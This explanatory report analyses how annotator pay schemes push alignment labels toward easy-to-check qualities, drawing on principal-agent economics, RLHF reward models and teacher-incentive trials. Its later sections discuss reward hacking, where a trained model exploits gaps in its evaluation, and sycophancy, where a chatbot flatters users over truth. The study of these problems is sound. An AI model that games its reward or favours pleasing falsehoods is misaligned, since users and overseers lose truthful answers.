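# Why paid annotators drift toward easy-to-verify work, and what alignment data loses

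## How alignment data is bought, checked and paid for

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them first on enormous amounts of text and then on alignment data, which consists of human judgements about how the models should behave. Paid annotators produce this data by comparing a model's answers, grading them, writing tasks and ideal solutions, or attacking the model to find out where it fails. AI companies mostly hire annotators through data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which may use subcontractors. In this report, "buyer" means the AI company or vendor that commissions the work and sets its terms.

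A buyer can easily see whether an annotator finished an item, how long it took and whether it is in the right format. Checking whether the judgement was right can take as long as making it, or longer. If pay and further work depend on what the buyer can easily see, annotators may put more effort into format and speed and less into, say, truthfulness. This report calls that shift drift. How likely it is depends first on what annotators hand over and on what terms.

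### From one label to a reward model

A preference label records which of two answers an annotator judged better. Most companies keep secret how their labels are made, but the chip maker NVIDIA is an exception. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released about 40,000 labelled comparisons and the instructions behind them, so an outsider can trace most of the process that produced a label.

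Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fairly small data contract, worth about $500,000. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches for about six weeks. Buyers expect to throw away a good part of the early batches and hope that the data visibly improves their model by the fourth or fifth week. Whether the model improves is a test of the data's quality, but it covers thousands of labels at once and comes weeks after any one annotator has moved on.

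NVIDIA bought its labels from Scale AI and, for languages other than English, from a vendor called Translated. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, averaging some 20 to 30 judgements each on the items that were kept. For each item, NVIDIA took a real user's prompt from a public collection and had two models answer it. Annotators rated both answers for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then placed the pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They were allowed to search the web to check facts but not to use AI tools.

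They also write justifications. The longer one must be 50 to 250 words, open with a set phrase and contain no grammatical errors. It must leave out any links the annotator used for fact-checking. A reviewer who has only the justification can judge its form in seconds, but has to redo the fact-check from the beginning.

Three to five annotators judge each pair independently. NVIDIA keeps the three scores that lie closest together, averages them and rounds the result. If four annotators give +2, +2, +1 and −3, NVIDIA discards the −3, and the other three average 1.67, which rounds to +2. If the closest three scores span more than two points, NVIDIA drops the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator missed something important. This filtering removes careless outliers, but it would also remove the score of an annotator who was the only one of four to look up a claim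 and find it false. Agreement in the finished data is very high, at 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Annotators can agree on a wrong answer, though, and Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement partly to the filtering.

The labels then train a reward model, a model that scores answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with his book, gives the standard formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

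P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. If two answers have equal scores, an annotator should be equally likely to prefer either; if A leads by 2 points, the annotator should prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices annotators made, and the company then trains its chatbot to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most training uses only which answer the annotator preferred and ignores how strong the preference was. If annotators judged answers by layout and nobody checked the facts, the scores will reflect layout.

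Red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for inputs that make a model behave badly, goes through fewer steps. The annotator talks to the model until it produces something false, biased or toxic, then submits the conversation. A reviewer confirms the failure, and the company uses it to test or retrain the model. A red-teamer whose attacks all fail may have nothing to submit, however good the attacks were, whereas an annotator comparing answers has a label to submit whichever answer wins.

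### What an annotator's income depends on

Advertised rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and specialist physicists $170. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily tally of vacancies, one platform advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026, and another advertised $24. These rates don't show how many hours of work contractors will get. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of roughly $133 each.

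*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced on 30 September 2025, gives the fullest account of working terms for lower-paid data workers. The union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

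Some buyers pay a piece rate, a sum per completed or accepted item. Academic projects publish their terms more often than companies do. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), for example, paid $5 for 40 labels, which were expected to take half an hour at most. That is 12.5 cents and up to 45 seconds a label. An annotator who spends 90 seconds on each earns $5 an hour instead of $10. *MMVU* (2025), a test of how well models understand expert-level videos, paid for time instead, expressly to stop annotators rushing, and had them record their screens to prove their hours. Flat pay like this does not vary with measured performance. A bonus makes hourly pay depend partly on quality. *MRMR* (2025) paid $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%, so a validator's opinion of the work could change pay by around 70 cents an hour.

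Time limits can turn nominally hourly pay into something close to a piece rate. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes to judge a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that on some projects a task expired when its time ran out, and the annotator got nothing. The same person had done red-teaming with a two-hour limit and was paid nothing for those two hours if the model had not broken by then.

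Before work is accepted, buyers test annotators with gold questions, whose answers they already know, and with spot checks, in which a trusted reviewer judges items picked at random. Only 14% of the union's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and some said that vendors rejected their work without giving a reason. The former Outlier worker recalled that managers advised people who wanted to appeal a bad mark to bring their average up by submitting more good items.

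Losing access to the work costs an annotator far more than a rejected item does. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. Finding new work also often means unpaid time, since 53% reported no pay for qualification tests and only 30% reported pay for time spent waiting for tasks. So even an annotator on flat pay has a strong reason to look good on whatever the vendor measures.

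Often, though, the work ends for reasons unrelated to quality. Josh Dzieza's magazine report on Mercor, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She installed monitoring software and joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it about a week later. Longreads (2026) excerpts a first-person account by the screenwriter Fowler, whom four platforms hired and dismissed on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change." Workers presumably have less to gain from a reputation for careful work when they may be dismissed within days, though neither Dzieza nor Fowler measured whether anyone became less careful.

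Annotators can reliably describe their own terms, such as losing two hours' pay when a timer ran out, and explain why they hurried. Their testimony is weaker evidence of how common such terms are. The union recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably favours people with a grievance, and its sample includes search raters and content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers. A few of its figures also conflict (the text calls 31% "nearly a quarter"). WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports a much larger survey, of over 5,000 platform data workers, in which about 73% fell into a group who often do the work temporarily or sporadically, some of them as a pastime. The American accounts also don't cover the workforce that GIZ (2026), the German development agency, studied in South Asia, Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. Nobody in these accounts compared hurried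 labels with careful ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing annotators' conditions, concedes that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited."

### Easy and hard checks, and four routes of drift

A quality is easy to check if a reviewer can judge it quickly and reliably, and hard to check if a reliable judgement needs a lot of time, scarce expertise or a long wait. In Lambert's example of an easy check, a user asks for a description of the ocean in lower-case letters only, and a line of code can determine whether the answer complies. Checking whether a forty-page summary left out the clause that matters takes hours of reading. Judging whether a drug dose is right for a given patient takes a clinician, and finding out whether career advice was any good may take two years. Anyone can form a quick opinion on these harder questions, but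 it wouldn't be reliable. The same quality can also be easy to check in one case and hard in another. Truthfulness is easy to check when the question is who won a football final, but hard to check for most questions worth asking an expert.

Annotators can drift toward easy checks even within a single item. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about blood-pressure medicine might notice that one has a clear table and the other a typo, and choose the one with the table without looking up either dose. The label is submitted on time and looks the same as one from an annotator who checked the doses.

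Annotators can also drift by choosing easier items, such as skipping a long contract and taking a request to make an email friendlier. More than 60% of respondents to the union survey skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because the time allowed is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. But skipping is sometimes the right choice. Google's contractors used to have instructions to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but Android Authority reported in December 2024 that the rule had just changed. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the new policy encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. A ban on skipping keeps hard items in the data, but annotators may then give those items too little attention.

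Annotators who write tasks have a third way to make their work easier. Someone asked for ten difficult questions about a document can write ten that each ask for a date. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) offers partial evidence of this. Outside annotators, paid a piece rate, wrote conversations for testing systems that answer from documents, and in-house annotators, paid by the hour, reviewed them. An automated comment that the writer had not followed the instructions on complexity appeared on 74% of the conversations the reviewers rejected and 60% of those they accepted, often after editing. The writers fell short of the complexity the buyer had asked for. It is unclear whether the piece rate was the cause, because the two groups differed in more than pay, and the paper warns that reviewers may have preferred their own style.

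The last way alignment data loses hard-to-check work is that buyers don't order it. This can happen even if annotators don't change how they work, and changing how they are paid won't fix it. A manager with a fixed budget may order 10,000 short chats that people can rate in minutes, because following 200 users for six months would cost more and finish too late. An advertisement from the vendor Turing for raters of Google's workplace tools limits each conversation to five turns, too few to show whether the help still held up a month later. In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quoted guidelines for Google's chatbot Bard that told raters "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check"; one training example concerned doses of the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. NVIDIA's annotators had to skip every request for medical, legal,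 financial or insurance advice. The instructions call these areas high-risk, so the rule probably reflects caution more than the cost of checking, but the data still lacks those comparisons. Buyers can also pay to make a hard quality easier to check, which is why Mercor's clients commission rubrics, written lists of criteria for grading an answer.

### Three explanations of a poor label

An annotator might prefer a tidy answer with the wrong lisinopril dose to a plain answer with the right one. Drift toward easy-to-verify work may not be the reason, even though it seems a likely one.

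The annotator may have withheld effort because the pay did not make it worthwhile to spend five minutes with a search engine, which would have exposed the error. Incentives directly affect how much effort annotators put in.

Alternatively, the annotator may have been unable to judge the dose, and would have got it wrong even with a whole afternoon to work on it. Only 13% of the union's respondents said they never receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. A bonus for accuracy does little to help an annotator in this position, who needs training, a specialist colleague or permission to skip the task.

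The annotator may also have seen the error and still preferred the worse answer, perhaps because it was warmer or agreed with something he already believed. Lambert attributes sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and endorsing their views, partly to such preferences, which buyers seldom think to cover in their instructions. In this case the label is an honest report of a preference the buyer did not want. For a poem or a tone of voice, even calling the label poor may be wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to monitor and reward annotators, starts from the problem that annotators differ and no true label exists for each comparison, so an unusual choice need not be an error.

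One way to separate the explanations is to give the same annotator the same item again, with no time limit and a reward for finding the correct dose. An annotator who had withheld effort should now find the dose and change the label, while one who cannot judge the item will still miss it. One who really prefers the worse answer may report the correct dose and still choose the tidy answer. Ordinary production data contains no such second round, and time limits make the explanations even harder to separate. The Telus rater who stops after five minutes because the sixth is unpaid is withholding effort in the economist's sense, which does not imply laziness. But if the software closes the task at five minutes, he could not have judged the video properly at any rate of pay.

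## Why pay for checked work draws effort from unchecked work

Economists have a standard account of what happens when someone pays for one part of a job while hoping for another. It belongs to the theory of principals and agents, in which a principal (here the buyer) hires an agent (the annotator) whose effort the principal cannot see. Early models gave the agent a single choice, how hard to work, and the principal a single noisy measure of the result. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through the simplest version. The best bonus, as a share of the value of output, is

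b = 1 / (1 + r·s²·c″)

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk, s² is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how fast extra effort becomes harder to give. A less noisy measure always justifies a higher bonus, and a higher bonus always brings more of the one thing the principal wants. An agent in this model can fail only by doing too little, because there is no wrong thing to do. Gibbons finds it embarrassing that the model "cannot even express" the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B."

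Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an agent with several activities, some easier to measure than others. They had in mind a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. When a job has several parts, pay affects how people divide their attention among them as well as how hard they work.

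### Two activities, one measure

Suppose an annotator spends t1 minutes per item on format, such as polishing the written justification, and t2 minutes on truth, by looking up the claims. The buyer can score the format but not the truth.

B1 is the value to the buyer of one more minute on format, and B2 is the value of one more minute on truth. The annotator's private cost, C(t1, t2), covers tiredness, boredom and whatever else he could have done with the time. One more minute on format adds C1 to that cost, and one more minute on truth adds C2. C11 and C22 measure how quickly C1 and C2 rise as he spends more time on the same activity. C12 measures how much a minute on one activity raises the cost of the next minute on the other.

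The format score equals t1 plus noise with variance s1², since two reviewers may score the same justification differently. The buyer pays a flat sum plus a1 for each point. To an annotator who dislikes risk, the job is worth

flat sum + a1·t1 − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a1²·s1²

The last term is what he would give up to avoid the gamble. It grows with the square of the rate, so doubling a1 quadruples it.

The bonus in this model rises in a straight line with the agent's score, though real bonuses often have thresholds. Holmstrom and Milgrom rely on their earlier result that straight-line pay is best for an agent who keeps adjusting his effort as he watches his score build up. Gibbons adds the practical point that an agent who has passed a threshold has no further incentive from the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits piece rates and commissions over short periods. It therefore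 fits payment per item better than suspension, which works more like a threshold.

The annotator adds minutes on format until the next one costs him exactly what it earns. Truth earns nothing, so he adds minutes on truth until the next one would cost him something:

C1 = a1 and C2 = 0

Even under the second condition, he may prefer spending a few minutes on fact-checking to doing none, because he finds it interesting or would be ashamed to skip it. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus for it.

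Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the annotator's cost, in cents, be

C = t1²/2 + t2²/2 + t1·t2/2 − 6(t1 + t2)

The final term makes the first minute of either activity worth 6 cents to him for its own sake, and the squared terms gradually wear that pleasure out. The cross term reflects the fact that both activities use the same attention, so a minute on format makes the next minute on truth half a cent more costly. The two conditions become

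t1 + t2/2 − 6 = a1 and t2 + t1/2 − 6 = 0

and their solution is t1 = 4 + 4·a1/3 and t2 = 4 − 2·a1/3.

On flat pay, the annotator spends 4 minutes on format and 4 on truth. At a rate of 3 cents, he spends 8 minutes on format and 2 on truth, and at 6 cents he spends 12 on format and none on truth. The buyer has not told him to stop checking facts, and fact-checking pays no less than before. His total time rises from 8 minutes to 10 and then 12, so a buyer who looks only at time on task would think he had become more diligent.

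A time limit makes the loss worse. If the software closes the item after 8 minutes, the annotator paid 3 cents spends 7 minutes on format and 1 on fact-checking. Each extra minute on format now takes a full minute from fact-checking, compared with half a minute when there was no limit and he could work longer.

### The best rate for the measured activity

Payment moves money from the buyer to the annotator and cancels out when the two are taken together. The most efficient rate is therefore the one that maximises their joint surplus:

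B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a1²·s1²

The flat sum then divides the surplus, and has to be large enough for the annotator to accept the job.

To find the best rate, raise a1 by one cent and follow the consequences. C2 has to stay at zero, so each extra minute on format changes the time on truth by −C12/C22 minutes. An extra minute on format is thus worth B1 − B2·C12/C22 to the buyer. It costs the annotator a1, and the small change in fact-checking costs him nothing, because C2 is zero. Keeping C1 equal to the new rate means that the extra cent buys 1/(C11 − C12²/C22) minutes on format. It also adds r·s1²·a1 to the cost of risk. At the best rate the gain and the loss are equal:

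(B1 − B2·C12/C22 − a1) / (C11 − C12²/C22) = r·s1²·a1

Solving for a1 gives equation 7 in Holmstrom and Milgrom's article:

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

The numerator is the value of a minute spent on format, minus the value of the fact-checking it displaces. The denominator discounts that value for risk. If the two activities do not interact, C12 is zero and the formula reduces to a version of the old one-task result, B1/(1 + r·s1²·C11).

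Suppose an annotator doesn't mind risk (r = 0) and a minute on format is worth 4 cents to the buyer. If a minute on truth is also worth 4 cents, the best rate is 4 − 4 × ½ = 2 cents. If a minute on truth is worth 8 cents, the best rate is zero.

| Rate for format (cents) | Minutes on format | Minutes on truth | Annotator's private cost | Joint surplus if B2 = 4 | Joint surplus if B2 = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
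| 0 | 4 | 4 | −24 | 56 | 72 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −18 | 58 | 66 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

A negative cost is a benefit, so at the flat rate the annotator gets 24 cents' worth of satisfaction from the work itself. When truth is worth 8 cents a minute, the work is worth 48 cents to the buyer in every row, because each minute gained on format adds exactly as much value as the half-minute lost on truth takes away. The bonus therefore only tires the annotator, without making the work more valuable to the buyer.

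If truth were worth 10 cents a minute, the formula would give a rate of −1, which is a fine for good formatting. An annotator would lose nothing by formatting badly on purpose to avoid the fine, so the best rate the buyer can set in practice is zero.

The results so far depend on C12 being positive, which makes the two activities substitutes. Changing the cross term to −t1·t2/2 makes them complements, so a minute on format makes the next minute on truth easier. If the constant also falls from 6 to 2, flat pay still produces 4 minutes of each, but a rate of 3 cents a minute for format produces 8 minutes on format and 6 on truth. When both activities are worth 4 cents a minute, the best rate is 6 cents. It exceeds the value of format alone because each extra minute on format adds half a minute of fact-checking.

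A buyer can sometimes choose which of these cases applies. If the template requires annotators to quote the sentence in a source that settles the claim, they have to do most of the fact-check to fill it in, whereas following a grammar rule doesn't help them check facts. NVIDIA told annotators to leave links out of their justifications, which removed one possible complement to fact-checking, though an annotator can also paste a link without reading the page.

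The split between format and truth is an application of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, not a finding from experiments on annotators. Even *How Humans Help LLMs*, which models contracts for preference annotators specifically, has them choose a single hidden level of quality, so in the model they cannot trade one kind of quality for another.

### When flat pay is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 is a stronger result, and they introduce it with home remodelling. Delays can badly disrupt a household, yet remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Their explanation is that commercial work is more standardised, so commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. A homeowner mostly cannot, and a bonus for speed would come out of the builder's courtesy and attention to detail. (They concede that another explanation is plausible: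 homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void the clause.)

The proposition rests on three assumptions. First, how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on his total time, not on how he divides it between the two activities. Second, he is happy to work up to some number of minutes without a bonus. Third, the job is worth nothing if he spends no time on the unmeasured activity. Under these conditions, the best linear contract pays a flat sum and no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

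The proof shows that flat pay serves the buyer better than either a bonus or a penalty for format. Suppose an annotator is content to work for 8 minutes on an item. On flat pay he doesn't care how he divides them, so he follows the buyer's instructions and spends, say, 3 minutes on format and 5 on truth. If the buyer adds a bonus for format, even a tenth of a cent, a minute on format earns more than a minute on truth, so he moves all his time to format and the label becomes worthless. He may also work past 8 minutes, which takes more effort without improving the label. If the buyer instead penalizes format, he drops it altogether and stops before the 8 minutes are up.

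The collapse is sudden because the activities are perfect substitutes. In the earlier numerical example they are only partial substitutes, so the drift is gradual. The assumption that truth is essential also fits some items better than others. A label comparing two medical answers may well be worthless if no one has checked the dose, but a comparison of two birthday poems involves no facts to check.

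The case for flat pay depends most of all on the care annotators would take without a bonus, because that is all flat pay protects. If the annotator in the numerical example takes no pleasure in the work, the 6 becomes 0, and on flat pay the annotator does nothing. A rate of 4 cents for formatting gets 4 minutes of formatting and no fact-checking, and no other formatting rate would produce any fact-checking either. This buyer should pay the bonus, since tidy labels are all the buyer can get.

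We can't tell from theory how much of that care annotators bring. A physician who is bothered by a wrong dose may bring a lot, and someone whom a platform may drop tomorrow may bring less. Chaigneau (2026) models how firms choose managers. In the model, firms do best to choose managers who already lean toward the poorly measured part of the job, which lets the firm pay strongly for the measured part. The annotator example shows why this might work. If the first minute of fact-checking is worth 9 cents to an annotator instead of 6, she spends 2 minutes on format and 8 on fact-checking under flat pay, and 6 minutes on each with a bonus rate of 3 cents. The same bonus left the first annotator with 2 minutes of fact-checking.

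An hourly contract does not necessarily meet the conditions of Proposition 1, because the threat of unpaid suspension can still reward speed and format. To get the benefit of flat pay, a buyer would also have to stop using the easy measures to decide who keeps working.

### Why a better measure may not help

A buyer who suspects drift and measures format more precisely, with a second reviewer or an automatic checker, can end up with less fact-checking. In equation 7, noise appears only in the denominator, as part of the discount for risk. Suppose that r·s1² is 4/3 and that both activities are worth 4 cents a minute. The best rate is then 1 cent, and the annotator spends 5 minutes 20 seconds on format and 3 minutes 20 seconds on truth. Removing the noise entirely doubles the best rate, which raises the time on format to 6 minutes 40 seconds and cuts the time on truth to 2 minutes 40 seconds.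 The buyer is better off overall, despite the loss of fact-checking. When truth is worth 8 cents a minute, precision makes no difference, because the best rate is zero however good the format score is.

Holmström and Milgrom therefore conclude that it can be right to pay nothing for a desirable activity, even when it can be measured with perfect reliability. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. Holmström said "Don't incentivize competing tasks" in a lecture that MIT Sloan reported. A buyer who wants more truth can find a way to measure it or reward format less.

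So far the format score has measured format, but many scores mix several things in proportions that differ from what the buyer values. The economist George Baker showed what this implies for pay, and Gibbons illustrates the point with a small model. Suppose an annotator spends u minutes checking claims and v minutes polishing the write-up. The label is worth 3u + v to the buyer, because checking matters most, but a reviewer who skims the write-up gives it a score of u + 3v. The annotator's cost is u²/2 + v²/2, so spending more time on one activity does not raise the cost of the other. The model also assumes that nobody minds risk.

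With a bonus of b per point, the annotator chooses u = b and v = 3b. In general, if the value weights are f1 and f2 and the score weights are g1 and g2, the best bonus is

b = (f1·g1 + f2·g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f| / |g|)·cos θ

The bars give the overall size of each set of weights, and θ is the angle between the two sets when they are drawn as arrows. If value and score weight the activities in the same proportions, cos θ is 1. If the score rewards only activities that have no value, cos θ is 0 and no bonus is worth paying. In the example, cos θ and the best bonus are both 0.6. With that bonus, the annotator spends 0.6 minutes on checking and 1.8 on polish, while the ideal would be 3 and 1. The resulting surplus is 36% of what a perfectly aligned score would allow.

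Noise does not appear in this formula. Averaging the scores of ten skimming reviewers gives a steadier score, but the annotator still spends three times as long on polish as on checking. A buyer would do better to pay for a score with a smaller angle, or for a second score to use alongside the first. Gibbons and Kaplan describe both options in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*.

A score can correlate well with an expert's view of the work even when it has drawn effort away from more useful work. Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, gives an example in Education Next. Suppose that a testing programme leads every school to spend three weeks each spring on test preparation that builds few lasting skills. Because all the schools do it, differences in scores still track differences in achievement, and a statistician would find nothing wrong with the test, even though the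 pupils have lost three weeks of lessons. The loss is greatest where teachers have strong professional norms, because the lessons there would have been better.

The same could happen with annotators. In a pilot, careful annotators may write longer justifications, so length would predict accuracy. Once pay depends on length, everyone writes more. The careful annotators may still write the most, so length would still predict accuracy, but everyone has less time for checking.

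Some actions raise a score without creating any value. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) mentions the bank Wells Fargo, where strong but misaligned bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. After 25 years of work on incentives, he believed that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their own employees, and sometimes do without pay for performance entirely.

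### From missing labels to a model's answers

Labels based on layout produce a reward model that scores layout, and the company then trains its chatbot to raise that score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this last step in the abstract by examining what happens to a quality people value when a machine optimises a score that omits it.

Their world has L attributes. A person always prefers more of each, but the machine's score depends on only some of them. The attributes share a limit, so once the machine reaches it, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine's only aim is to raise the score, and it continues until the score is as high as the limit allows.

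Theorem 1 states that if this process settles down, every attribute omitted from the score ends up at its floor. If the score includes layout but not truth, and truth is still above its floor, the machine could raise the score by giving up a little truth and using the freed resources to improve layout. The process would therefore not have settled yet.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable or the gains elsewhere might be large. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first is that, for every level of overall value, the set of possible states of the world at least that good is compact (closed, and bounded in every direction). The second is that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Optimising the score then eventually pushes overall value below any given level. When the first condition holds, it is typically because of diminishing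 returns. Swapping some truth for better layout may be worthwhile at first, but each further swap gains less and loses more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designers put only the first two into the score, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Optimising that score raises overall value at first, but the gains level off and then reverse. With all four attributes at 5, overall value is 20. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, the other two can reach about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that scoring any other two attributes also eventually reduces overall value.

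Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, the machine in this model does nothing unless the score rewards it. An annotator on a modest bonus still checks some facts out of interest or pride. Because the machine has no such motive, a partial drop in fact-checking among annotators could in principle cause a much larger drop in the chatbot's truthfulness.

Chatbot training may not match the assumptions closely. A model that is still improving may get better at both layout and facts, because it has not reached any shared limit. Companies can also stop training before the score reaches its maximum, and in the recommender example a designer who stopped early enough would have benefited. Real labels also partly reflect truth, since annotators catch some errors.

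Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax one of these assumptions. They apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to a trained model that behaves as though it gives some weight to its evaluation and some to what its designers want. The model divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. Their Proposition 1 shows that any quality the evaluation leaves out still receives no more effort than the designers would choose, and strictly less whenever every quality receives some effort. This happens because the evaluation adds weight to every quality it covers, so the omitted ones carry less relative weight. They also discuss qualities that an evaluation covers badly. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing falsehood, a reward model will give too much weight to pleasing the user.

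Some of their claims are too strong. They say a model will put too much effort into any quality whose weight in the evaluation exceeds its true value. But all the qualities share a fixed amount of effort, so one with slightly too much weight can still lose effort to one weighted at ten times its true value. They also call reward hacking, the exploiting of gaps in an evaluation, "not a correctable bug", but their proof assumes that the evaluation's coverage is fixed. Designers can change how much effort an omitted quality gets by extending the evaluation to cover it.

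Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the score omits. If the score is suitably chosen, every gain in it is then a gain in real value, but someone has to know what the omitted attributes are and how to keep them constant. The second is to revise the score during training. Revision alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because a machine might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a small gain in score. If the machine wastes nothing, the person can score the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Small enough steps then bring real improvement, as long as the person keeps updating which attributes are scored.

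A buyer could make such revisions between batches of labels, which arrive weekly in Lambert's example, by changing the instructions or the checks. In the theorem, however, the person can see the current level of every attribute at each revision, including those outside the score. To see the level of truthfulness, the buyer would have to pay someone to look up the claims in at least a sample of the answers.

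## What measured pay did to teachers, factory workers and crowd workers

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for measured work pulls effort away from unmeasured work when the two compete for the same attention. To test this, researchers need a second measure of the work that doesn't affect anyone's pay. Economists have obtained such measures in schools, factories and a charity mailing. There is less evidence for online piecework and hardly any for preference labels.

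### Prizes for exam results in Kenya

In 1998 the Dutch charity International Child Support began offering prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared these schools with 50 similar ones that were not offered prizes. The schools had been assigned to the two groups at random. The prizes ranged from bed linen worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. They went to all the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the schools with the best or most improved average results on the government's district exams. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, the charity gave any pupil who missed an exam 15 out of 100 (zero in English), less than guessing would usually earn.

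The charity also gave its own exams, which were free and did not count toward the prizes, and researchers visited the schools unannounced to see which teachers were there. The table shows the difference between the incentive schools and the others. SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would lift a pupil in the middle of the ranking past about 4% of the others.

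| Outcome | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 SD | +0.22 SD | +0.03 SD |
| Pupils sitting the district exams | +6.4 points | +7.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Marks on the district exams | +0.05 SD | +0.14 SD | +0.08 SD |
| Marks on the charity's exams | +0.05 SD | −0.02 SD | too few schools |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |
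| Teachers present at school | −1.4 points | +0.2 points | not measured |
| Pupils reporting homework | −4.5 points | −0.8 points | not measured |
| Test-preparation sessions | +4.2 points | +7.4 points | not measured |

By the second year the schools were clearly doing better on the prize formula, mostly because more of their pupils took the exams. The formula counted an absent pupil as averaging about 13 marks across the seven subjects, while pupils who came averaged 38. Having another 7% of pupils sit the exams therefore added about 1.8 marks to a school's average. Better marks among the pupils who sat them added only about 1 more. The dropout rate did not change, so the extra candidates were enrolled pupils who would otherwise have missed the exams.

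Some of the better marks probably came from exam technique. Teachers often use preparation sessions to tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question unanswered. The charity's second-year English exam included four fairly hard multiple-choice questions among 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. Pupils at the incentive schools gained 3.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 2.2 on the others, a statistically significant difference.

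Teachers were absent about 20% of the time, and the prizes did not change that. They did not set more homework either, although 75% of those interviewed said they had done so because of the programme. Annotators could likewise tell a buyer that a bonus made them check more facts when it had not.

It is less clear how long the gains lasted. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2003) concluded in *Teacher Incentives*, an earlier version of the paper, that pupils did not keep them. They were more cautious in 2010. The advantage on the prize formula had disappeared, as one would expect once nobody had a reason to get pupils to sit the exam, but too many pupils had left the sample to tell whether learning had faded.

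The Kenyan trial, which critics of performance pay often cite as an example of teaching to the test, shows effort going where the prizes were, but it doesn't show that other work suffered. Attendance was as bad as before. The estimated effect on the charity's exams is close to zero but imprecise, with a 95% range from a loss of about 0.14 SD to a gain of about 0.11 SD. Even the difference between the effects on the district exams and the charity's exams is not statistically significant.

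### Bonuses for test scores in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, with bonuses at 200 government-run rural schools and none at 100 others. Teachers earned 500 rupees, then about $11, for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores. In the first year, they earned bonuses only for improvement beyond 5 points. The bonus depended on the scores of a teacher's own pupils in half of the incentive schools, and on the whole school's scores in the other half. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

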